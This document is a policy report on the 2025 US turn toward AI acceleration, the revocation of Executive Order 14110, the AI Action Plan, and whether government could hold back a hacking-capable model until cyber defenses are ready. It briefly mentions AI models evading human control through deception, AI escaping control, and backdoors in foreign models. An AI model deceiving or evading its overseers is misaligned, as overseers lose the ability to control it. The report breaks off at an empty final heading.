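# The 2025 US shift toward AI acceleration and government control over when AI models are released

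## What a government hold on an AI release is

A government hold on an AI release is a period in which a company has finished an AI model but does not yet offer it to some or all outside users because officials have ordered or asked the company to wait. Governments have long required drug and aircraft makers to wait in this way, but the idea is new for AI. In the United States, it came up while the government was promoting faster AI development. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), and six months later the administration released an AI Action Plan that described AI as a race to be won. Then, in April 2026, an American company announced a model so good at finding security flaws that the company declined to sell it to the public. This raised the question of whether the government could have made companies hold back such models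 until the world's computers were better protected against them.

### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and images for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine that model, usually alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

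After that, the question is who may use the model. Staff can use it inside the company to write software or run research before anyone outside knows it exists. A limited preview opens it to selected outsiders, and a public release opens it to anyone who signs up. A closed model runs on machines the developer controls, and customers reach it through a website or programming interface. With an open-weight model, the developer lets anyone download the parameters (the numbers that training produced). A company can switch off an interface within hours, but nobody can recall parameters that others have already downloaded.

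A hold on release affects only the later steps. The developer can keep using the model internally, and the *International AI Safety Report* points out that outsiders know very little about models in internal use. So a hold can keep a model from hackers who would have bought access to it, but it doesn't stop thieves or limit what the developer does with the model.

### Why hacking ability makes timing matter

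On April 7, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The general-purpose model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix software before attackers had a comparable model.

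The same search can help a maintainer fix a software flaw or an attacker exploit it, and the attacker has less to do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the contest as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. Both the attacker and the defender have to find the flaw. The attacker then has to write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw) and strike, while the defender has to build, test and ship a patch, then wait for people to install it. In each round, an attacker with a working exploit does damage of *d* × (1 − *c*), where *d* is the harm done when nobody has the patch and *c* is the share of machines that have it. That share is zero until the patch ships, then rises at a fixed rate. If a tenth of all machines install the patch each round, an attacker can still do half the original damage five rounds after it ships. Shipping the patch can also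 help an attacker find the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one.

Landolt and colleagues calculate that the defender does best by getting the model early while the attacker goes without. Releasing it to everyone at once speeds up both sides but still leaves the attacker with the shorter path, and withholding it from everyone leaves both sides with the previous generation of tools. The calculations use a panel of language models' estimates of the players' abilities, so I would not rely on the exact figures. The defender's advantage also lasts only while the attacker cannot get an equally good model elsewhere.

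In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer". The buffer ends on its own because the cost of matching a given level of ability falls fast once somebody has reached it. Toner therefore thinks that any attempt to restrict such an ability permanently would fail, and that the buffer's value depends on what defenders get done during it.

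Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing* reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Repair went more slowly. Maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. That count came early in the 90 days customarily allowed for fixing a flaw before disclosure, so it understates the eventual number of patches. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) covered a longer period and found that firms with early access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, and took no longer than before to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. Mosk could see when vendors issued fixes, but not when users installed them.

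Most of the delay comes from installing patches. The telecoms company Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. They fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a federal list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and the median time to a full patch was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier.

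Cyber readiness means that operators have patched and defended important computer systems well enough to withstand a new model's hacking abilities. There is no agreed way to measure it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight releases, lists the time between getting a model and having working protection as one of the things researchers have not yet measured.

### Four questions about any hold

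A release hold is a period in which a developer keeps a finished model from some or all outside users. Holds differ in who decides on them, whether the developer must comply, what ends them, and which users they exclude.

Mythos Preview is a useful first case because Anthropic, rather than a government, decided to hold the model back, and no law required it to. Anthropic meant to offer models of that class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. This condition applied to the model, so the company could have met it even while many of the world's servers remained unpatched.

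A hold is a mandated hold if the law requires the developer to wait, and a requested hold if officials ask it to wait without a legal order. A company that turns down a request can legally release its model, but the distinction is less clear in practice. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned clients in June 2026 that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become expected, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

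If a hold ends on a set date, the burden is on the government to find a reason to object before then, but if it ends on a condition, the burden is on whoever has to meet that condition. American drug law has moved from the first kind of hold to the second. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that under the 1938 act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to refuse a new drug, and if it did nothing the drug could go on sale. Amendments in 1962 lengthened the period to 180 days and made companies prove safety and effectiveness in clinical trials, and from then on a drug could not go on sale without the FDA's approval.

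*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls a selective hold "differential access", which means controlling who gets a model's hacking abilities so that defenders gain an advantage. Independent researchers who look for flaws in return for bounties did not get Mythos Preview. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and moved their efforts to other companies' products. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) favour managed access in *Beyond Glasswing* but acknowledge that it delays useful products, prevents outsiders from checking a developer's claims about its model, and divides organisations that have the model from those that do not.

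### Reports, tests, requests, approvals and recalls

People often call all of these "regulating releases", and only some of them hold anything back.

| Measure | Who decides when the model goes out | Does it bind? | What ends the wait | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | The developer | Yes, but only to file the report | There is no wait | Nobody |
| Duty to submit to testing | The developer, unless release depends on the result | Yes, to hand over the model | The end of the tests, if release must wait for them | Nobody, or everyone but the testers |
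| Requested hold | The developer, after officials ask | No | Whatever the two sides agree | Whomever officials name |
| Preclearance | A government body | Yes | Approval | Usually the whole public |
| Recall | A government body | Yes | Permission to return, if it comes | People who already had the model |

A duty to report, like the one in the 2023 order, gives officials information but no power to stop a release. Testing is closer to a hold, but how close depends on whether the company may release the model during testing, or after testers find something alarming.

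Preclearance rules, which include licensing and permitting, bar a company from releasing a product until a government body approves it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which the licence depends at least partly on experiments with the product. They doubt that simply copying it would suit frontier AI. Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed something close to it, a government licence for deploying a frontier model widely, in a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces. Tech Policy Press reported that some administration officials also spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI" in 2026, before the June order on voluntary review stated that it created no such requirement.

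A recall comes after release, and its success depends on how much of the product can be retrieved. In 1937, when a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the 234 gallons that remained. Officials can recall a closed model by making its developer shut down the service, as they did in June 2026 when an export-control order took two Anthropic models offline. They can't recall an open-weight model this way, because anyone who has downloaded it has their own copy.

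### Three invented cases

If a law required every developer to give a federal agency its newest model 30 days before anyone else outside the company got it, that would be a mandated hold with a fixed end date. The agency might use the month to scan government networks or warn the makers of vulnerable software. But the developer would release the model on day 31 whether or not the flaws had been fixed, and 30 days is shorter than Verizon's median of 43 days for patching flaws that attackers already use. If the preview were voluntary, it would be a requested hold with the same weakness.

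If officials forbid a developer to let any foreigner use its new model, and the company cannot tell which of its customers' employees are foreign, it can obey only by closing the service to everybody. The order then becomes a mandated hold on the whole public, or a recall if the model was already on sale. It ends when officials relent or when the company learns to check nationality, and neither depends on the state of anyone's defences. American hospitals and software makers lose the model too. In Landolt and colleagues' terms, this is an embargo, which gives the defender no head start.

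In the last case, a law keeps a model from the public until hospitals have patched their systems. This is the only hold that depends on cyber readiness, and it is by far the hardest to run. Health providers dealt with 6% of their identified risks in the first half of 2026, compared with 23% a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Fortified Health Security reported by Cybersecurity Dive. In a survey described by TechTarget, 44% of respondents from healthcare organisations said they were running devices that the maker no longer supported and that had known, unpatched flaws. If no one is writing patches for a device, a hold that waits for them will never end. A workable law would have to accept substitutes for patching, such as disconnecting old devices from the network, and specify how many hospitals must be ready and who counts them.

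A hold that lasts until organizations such as hospitals are ready would also need exceptions. Hospitals depend on suppliers who could use the withheld model to find flaws, so shutting those suppliers out would prolong the hold. Access alone would not make hospitals ready. Ee and Kraprayoon class hospitals and utilities as "trailing-edge organizations", which are short of security staff, tied to old systems, and need people and money before a powerful model is any use to them. Economists who study the disclosure of software flaws found that the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write a patch and short enough to make it hurry. Under an open-ended hold, a hospital has little reason to hurry because it knows the model will be withheld until it acts. A final date would give it a reason, but the hold could then end before anyone is ready.

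### What "politically implausible" means

This report examines the thesis that the American turn toward acceleration in 2025, together with China's progress, made it politically implausible for the government to hold back a model until cyber readiness was reached. The thesis rests on race framing, which describes AI policy as a contest with China in which delay at home helps the rival. At stake is the lead, meaning how far in time the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. President Trump made this argument in May 2026, after cancelling the signing of an earlier draft of the June order. He said the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", PBS reported.

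A mandated hold is plausible only if the government has the legal authority to impose it, officials are willing to use that authority, and the hold has enough support to keep others from reversing it. Calling a hold implausible doesn't mean that it is impossible or that it would be unwise.

Authority means a power, in a statute or in an order that rests on one, to make a private company delay a release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June order, names rural hospitals among the operators that agencies should help to defend themselves, but it contains no power to delay a release until those defenses are in place. Willingness to order a delay is easier to judge after the fact. Officials who say they oppose delay may still order one when a particular model frightens them, so their response to a dangerous model is better evidence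 than their speeches.

A hold needs political support for as long as it lasts. A 30-day hold may end before its opponents have organised. A hold that lasts until hospitals are ready for cyberattacks could take years, and it would have to survive lobbying, lawsuits, perhaps an election, and every Chinese model release in the meantime. The 2023 order did not survive a change of president. The thesis could therefore be right about a hold tied to cyber readiness even if a brief mandated hold disproved the broader claim that race framing rules out all holds.

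The absence of a hold is weak evidence for the thesis on its own. Officials may have lacked the authority to impose one or doubted that waiting would get anything patched, and neither reason need involve China. The strongest evidence would be cases in which officials had the power to delay a model, believed it was dangerous, and allowed its release because of the race with China.

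## The 2023 executive order and what its revocation removed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and orders, mostly on matters such as visas, hiring, housing and the government's own use of AI. In section 4.2, the part on frontier models, Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers to report on what they were building.

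### What developers had to report

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping amateurs make biological or nuclear weapons, evading human control through deception, and enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The last example closely fits Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced almost two and a half years after Biden signed the order. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous abilities.

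Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do before they train it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for capability until Commerce set its own technical conditions. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

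A count of operations measures the size of a training run but is a poor measure of what the resulting model can do. A developer whose model gained strong hacking abilities from a run below the threshold would not have had to report it. Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, submitted on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The threshold was also so high that, by Commerce's estimate, all or virtually all models in use in 2024 fell below it.

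Companies over the threshold had to tell the government about their current and planned training and how they protected it from tampering. They had to report who owned and held the model's parameters and how these were protected from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behavior out of a model, and what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could find software flaws and write exploits for them, but this interim duty did not require them to run such tests.

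### From a survey to a proposed rule

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents prepare American industry to support national defense. Commerce relied on the act's information-gathering provision, which allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can use that power to make a company answer questions about a model, but not to set the model's release date.

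On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as likely developers. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting requirement in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would email BIS if they planned a training run or a computing cluster above the thresholds within the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.

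Under this schedule, officials would usually have known that a large training run was coming, but customers could sometimes have had the finished model before officials learned what it could do. Suppose a developer gave notice on July 15 and received BIS's questions a week later. Its answers, including its test results, would be due on August 21, and nothing in the proposed rule would have prevented it from releasing the model on August 1.

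BIS expected the rule to cover zero to 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. Some of its reasons for wanting the reports had more to do with promoting AI development than restraining it. It wanted to know whether American models would be available to defense manufacturers, and whether the government needed to act to "stimulate development". It also wanted to know how reliable and secure the models were, and to prepare in case foreign adversaries or criminals used them.

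The comment period for the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule closed on October 11, 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished that November, and Commerce never finalized it.

### Clauses that came close to a hold

No clause in the order let the government delay a model's commercial release. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, summarized the order's main requirement for developers as sharing safety tests and other critical information. Several clauses addressed testing before use or limits on deployment, and a reader could mistake some of them for preclearance.

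| Clause | What it called for | Why it could not delay a model's release |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a), statement of policy | Ways to test and reduce AI systems' risks before anyone uses them | It created no duty for companies and gave no agency a power of approval |
| 4.2(a), reporting | Reports on training, security and test results | A company could release its model whatever the reports contained |
| 4.2(c), cloud computing | Rules making cloud providers bar foreign resellers that failed to report foreign customers' training runs | It restricted the resale of computing power |
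| 4.4(a), weapons risks | Recommendations to the president on regulating the training, deployment or publication of models that might help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | It produced only advice, and the advice did not cover hacking |
| 4.6, open-weight models | A public consultation, then recommendations to the president | It produced only advice |
| 8(b), healthcare | A policy on assessing AI health tools before they reach the market | It concerned planning for one kind of product |

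If a company had reported that its new model could hack into power stations, the order would have given officials no authority to stop the company from selling it. But they could have used the report to warn the power companies or ask the developer to wait.

Biden's order dealt with cyber readiness separately, through the operators of important systems. Agencies had to assess every year how AI might expose critical infrastructure to attack, and take steps toward making security guidelines compulsory for its owners. The defense and homeland security departments each had 180 days to complete a pilot project using AI to find and fix flaws in government systems. Delays in this work by a water utility or a federal agency would not have held up the release of any company's AI model.

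### Two orders in January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. According to a note in the U.S. Code, he did so through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. On January 23 he signed the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which dealt only with AI. Its text already calls the Biden order "revoked", and the Council on Foreign Relations describes it as building on a "day-one repeal". However, the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), gives January 23 as the date of the revocation.

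The first order cancelled Biden's instructions but left open what would happen to the actions agencies had already taken under them. The second, Order 14179, therefore directed three White House advisers to review all of those actions, including policies and regulations. If the advisers found that an action was an obstacle to American "global AI dominance", the agency responsible was to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so. Until that was done, the agency was to grant every exemption it lawfully could. The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write what became the AI Action Plan.

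The revocation ended a flow of information to the government. It also withdrew a president's decision to treat the development of frontier models as a matter for national defense law, which a later administration might have used as a basis for stronger measures. Many news reports describe the revocation as the end of federal limits on AI models, but there had been no federal limit on releases.

A president could fairly easily restore the reporting requirement with a new executive order. Revoking Biden's order left the Defense Production Act unchanged, and BIS traced its authority to run such surveys to a 2012 order that predates Biden's. Delaying a model's release would require a different legal power, as it would have under Biden.

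The January documents give only limited support to the claim that competition with China drove the change. Neither order 14179 nor the fact sheet mentions China. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said at the signing that the policy was "to dominate and to lead the world in AI", according to Axios (2025). The complaints in the fact sheet are about burdens on American companies and "ideological bias". The wish to stay ahead was not new, since Biden's order also stated that the speed of AI progress compelled the United States to lead. The documents show that the administration wanted faster development and saw its predecessor's rules as an obstacle, but they contain no argument that a delay of a particular length would let a rival catch up.

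### What survived

The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests models, survived the revocation because Biden's order does not mention it. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed an agreement that set up a framework for giving the institute access to their major new models before and after public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding.

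On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) accuses officials of using national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The tasks it lists differ less from the institute's earlier work than this accusation suggests. CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for demonstrable risks, with cybersecurity listed first, then biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess rival countries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and represent American interests against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

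Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The statement supports Carvao on the reasons officials gave for the body's existence, but MacKenzie has the stronger case on whether government staff still test frontier models for hacking ability.

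Later events support this. CAISI has since signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. A related consortium of more than 280 organizations, which NIST set up in 2023 to develop ways of measuring AI, continued too. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name, revised its research scope and invited new members (NIST, 2026). In October the data company Scale AI published a test of models' risks in chemistry through a partnership with CAISI, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls CAISSI, apparently after another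 name change.

### Needless control or lost warning

The old order required frontier developers to answer questions, which BIS estimated would take each company a few hundred hours a year, a trivial amount of work compared with developing a frontier model. The White House argued that the order threatened American technological leadership and imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI," but the second claim is hard to defend as a description of what these developers had to do.

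The complaint is stronger if it concerns where the order was heading, though it is then an objection to rules that nobody had yet written. Biden had asked for recommendations on regulating the deployment and publication of some models. Commerce could also change the reporting thresholds whenever it saw a need, without going back to Congress. A company could reasonably have worried in 2024 that the reports would become the basis for a licensing system. Axios reported that companies had been asking for a narrower approach, in which the government would focus on specific risks and work out how existing laws already applied to AI.

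Critics of the revocation say that the government lost early warning of dangerous abilities. Commerce made a similar argument in its 2024 proposal, saying that officials needed developers' test results to prepare for adversaries using these models. A legal duty would also have covered companies that prefer not to cooperate, and a new developer with no agreement would have had to report as soon as it planned a large enough training run. Under the voluntary system, CAISI has agreements with five named companies, and other companies can legally decline to take part.

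For hacking, though, the voluntary agreements may provide better warning than the reports would have. Under the agreements, government testers can try the model itself on problems the company never thought of, whereas the reports would have given officials a company's account of its own tests. Officials learn less from the agreements about models still in training and the location of large computing clusters.

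Public documents can settle only part of this dispute. They show that the legal duty to report ended and that the quarterly reports, which would have accounted for most of the supposed burden and the supposed warning, never began. The January 2024 survey is the only round of reporting that BIS described in its proposal. The Defense Production Act keeps companies' answers confidential unless the president decides otherwise, so outsiders can't check whether officials learned anything useful from them or whether answering slowed any company down.

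Anthropic was already withholding Mythos Preview from public release when it announced the model in April 2026. If Biden's order had still been in force, Anthropic would also have had to give Commerce the results of its tests of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, provided that the model's training had exceeded 10^26 operations. If Commerce had concluded from those results that a public release would be a disaster, it could have asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but the order gave it no power to require this.

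## The AI Action Plan and the case for racing

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which the January 2025 order had called for, on July 23, 2025. The full title adds "Winning the Race". Science adviser Michael Kratsios and AI adviser David Sacks signed the plan, as did Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser.

The plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* classes it as applying mainly to the government rather than to companies, so it could not have held back a model by itself. But officials could have used it to ask Congress for the power to hold back models, or to tell an agency to design a process for doing so. It also shows how they thought about releases nine months before Mythos Preview, when no particular model alarmed them.

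### Three pillars and a space race

The plan is divided into three pillars. It contains more than 90 policy goals, according to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The first pillar, on innovation, covers removing rules, supporting open-weight models and getting more organizations to use AI. The second covers data centers, chip factories, electricity and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The third, on diplomacy and security, combines selling American AI abroad with tighter export controls on chips. It also contains the passage on testing frontier models for national security risks.

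On its first page, the plan compares AI to the space race and says America must win this race too. The comparison doesn't fit very well with the plan's own account of winning. The race to the moon ended when somebody landed there. In AI, the plan says, the benefits go to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", because that country will set global standards. Ecosystems grow over years, and a country can lose ground in one year and recover it in the next. A month's delay would therefore rarely decide who has the largest ecosystem, though it could decide who lands on the moon first.

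The plan's introduction mentions competitors without naming any. Later passages cover censorship in Chinese models, China's fast-growing power grid and Chinese influence over international standards. The January documents contained less about China.

### Delay as a loss

One of the plan's first recommendations is for agencies to find, and then revise or repeal, anything that would "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". A release hold delays deployment, so an official who proposed one would have had to explain why it didn't fall under this instruction, though the word "unnecessarily" leaves some room to do so. The same part of the plan calls for reviewing consumer-protection investigations begun under President Biden and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules.

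The plan says Biden's 2023 order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), the transcript of an event held at the Washington think tank a week later, Kratsios went further and said the order had set "very weird, arbitrary limits around pre-deployment testing". The plan's criticism is fairer, because the order limited neither testing nor deployment.

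The plan comes closest to addressing release in its passage on open-weight models, which states that "whether and how to release" a model is fundamentally up to the developer. R Street reads this as affirming a right to choose how open a model should be. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, is more cautious in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a copy of the plan annotated by experts. A 2024 Commerce Department report had found too little evidence to rule out future restrictions on open-weight models, and Withers thinks the plan arguably leaves that position open.

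The sentence covers whether and how to release a model, but not when. A company that may decide whether to release a model can presumably decide when, so the natural reading leaves timing to the developer, whether it wants to hurry or wait. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it made the kind of decision that the plan had left to developers.

The plan cites hospitals as an example of a sector that is too slow to adopt AI. It attributes this to distrust of the technology, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards, and recommends a "try-first" culture. The passage does not address whether hospitals can withstand attacks by people using AI, although they are the hardest case for any policy that delays model releases until cyber defenses are ready.

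### Tests with no pass mark

The AI Action Plan warns in its third pillar that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, listing cyberattacks first. It recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for such risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Other agencies with expertise in cyber and weapons risks would help, and the government would recruit leading AI researchers to do the evaluations.

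The plan gives an unusual reason for testing American models. It argues that because America leads, the dangers in these models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will have in the near future. Testing a model therefore provides a kind of intelligence about other countries' future weapons, as well as a check on the model itself. Withers welcomed this idea. It may help explain why the plan has no pass mark, since an intelligence estimate doesn't need one.

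If CAISI had tested an unreleased model in late 2025 and found that it could break into the control systems of water utilities, the developer would presumably have learned of the result, because CAISI would have been working with it under the plan. The Department of Homeland Security could have warned the utilities through a new center for sharing information about AI threats. But the plan sets no threshold for an unacceptable result and gives no official the job of deciding what should follow. It includes no instruction for CAISI to recommend a delay and no request for Congress to grant the power to order one, so the developer could have released the model the next day.

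The plan never mentions release timing. It contains no waiting period, minimum notice before a launch or head start for defenders. Of the two passages closest to the subject, one calls for the government to work with industry to balance the "dissemination" of cutting-edge AI against national security, but the only action listed under it is helping developers protect themselves from hackers, disloyal employees and similar threats. The other suggests that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. A bad result could then matter wherever a regulator already had power over a product, as the FDA does with medical devices. The plan identifies no existing law that would let anyone delay the release of a general-purpose model.

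People who worry about AI risks welcomed the plan despite this gap. Anthropic praised its steps on safety testing and security coordination in a collection of reactions, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, puts the passage on testing at the top of its list. Bullock wrote that the government needs personnel, expertise and legal authorities to guard against these risks, and that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The plan provides for personnel and expertise but not for legal authorities.

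The administration supported some binding security rules. The plan's biosecurity section calls for requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and for enforcing this instead of relying on "voluntary attestation". The plan also calls for strong export controls, which cost American companies sales. So a general dislike of restrictions can't explain why the plan includes no hold on model releases. However, the export controls are meant to keep technology from rivals, and the DNA rule doesn't delay the release of any AI model.

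### Cyber readiness through adoption

The plan has a policy for cyber readiness, though it doesn't use the term. It notes that as models get better at writing software, they will become more useful to both attackers and defenders, and that many owners of critical infrastructure have little money. It says these owners can stay ahead of threats by continuing to adopt AI tools for defense.

Under the plan, Homeland Security would set up the information-sharing center and issue guidance to companies on "AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats", and agencies would share the AI vulnerabilities they know about. None of these actions would give money to poor water utilities. Much of the language also seems to concern weaknesses in AI systems, such as poisoned training data, whereas the flaws that later made Mythos Preview dangerous were in ordinary software.

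In the CNAS edition, Morgan Peirce called the plan's measures for responding to AI incidents welcome but insufficient. Peirce wanted the government and industry to write joint response plans and rehearse them before an attack, because existing partnerships mostly share information.

A more basic difficulty is that an ordinary commercial release gives attackers a new model on the same day as the defenders who are supposed to protect themselves with it. In the game that Landolt and colleagues modeled, defenders do best when they have the model first. The plan relies on defenders adopting new models, which is compatible with giving them a head start but doesn't provide one.

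### The race argument, premise by premise

Vice President JD Vance had set out much of the thinking behind the plan five months earlier, at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. The first of these summits had been about AI safety, but Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said his subject was "AI opportunity" and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025) described a three-way rift between a hands-off United States, a regulating Europe and a China expanding AI through state-backed companies. China, India and France signed the summit's agreement, but the United States and Britain did not, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025).

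Officials have spread the race argument over several speeches and documents. Put together as a case against release holds, it goes like this:

1. The first country to lead in AI gains a lasting advantage.
2. Rules slow the leader down.
3. The rival will not slow down.
4. So the government should not impose delay.

The plan supports the first premise with its claim about ecosystems and standards, and Kratsios gave a more concrete argument for it at CSIS. He said governments will feed their tax and health records into AI models and build public services on top of them. If the models come from an adversary, he argued, that will be a bigger problem than the spread of telephone networks built by the Chinese company Huawei. During the first Trump administration, he had spent a lot of time trying to persuade foreign ministers to replace Huawei equipment, often without success.

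It's a reasonable account of how an early advantage could last, but the Huawei story doesn't show that the country with the best technology wins. Kratsios said that ministers didn't want Western equipment, even though it was thought to be of higher quality, because the United States had no attractive package to sell them. The lesson for AI would be to offer complete systems with financing, as the plan proposes, rather than to release the best model a month earlier.

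Vance relied on the second premise throughout his Paris speech. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and credited America's open regulatory environment with attracting over half of the roughly $700 billion that the world was expected to spend on AI in 2028. When the plan came out, Trump likewise said in a speech reported by Fox News (2025) that too much regulation would "kill the source of American genius".

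Vance's examples were European laws on privacy and online content, which impose permanent costs on everything a company does. They are weak evidence about the effects of delaying a handful of models for a fixed time. American companies also kept their lead while Biden's reporting rules were in force, so the argument can't rest on every rule doing noticeable harm. Vance also argued that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out small ones, which is a fair worry about an expensive licensing system. Delaying only the most capable models would mainly affect the large companies themselves, though it could also affect a newcomer with its first frontier model.

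Vance didn't name China in Paris, but did so the next month when arguing for the third premise. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, Vance (2025) pointed out that China builds more commercial ships than the rest of the world combined, while the United States builds a tenth of one percent. Vance asked whether such a government would pass up the chance to use AI to undermine its rivals, and thought the answer was obvious. It probably is, but the race argument needs to show that China would gain ground during an American delay. When an interviewer raised the possibility of AI escaping human control, Vance didn't dismiss the idea of a pause, but worried that it would harm America in an arms race with China.

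Vance stated the conclusion most explicitly at the end of the Paris speech, after recalling holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. Vance said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. If countries held themselves back on AI, they would change the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. Vance added that this didn't mean throwing out all concerns about safety, "but focus matters". The sword is an odd choice for an argument against restraint. If the danger depends on who holds the weapon, the obvious policy is to control who gets it, as developers do when they release a model to trusted partners before the public.

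Even if all three premises are true, they don't rule out every kind of delay. The premises are about slowing the development of AI, whereas a hold delays its release. The developer can still use its model during a hold, though it loses sales that would have helped pay for the next one. To rule out a 30-day hold, the argument would need an estimate of how much of the lead would be lost in 30 days, and a reason to think that this loss outweighs the attacks prevented. Neither the plan nor the Paris speech includes these. As it stands, the argument is much stronger against a hold that might last for years than against a short one.

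### Objections and replies

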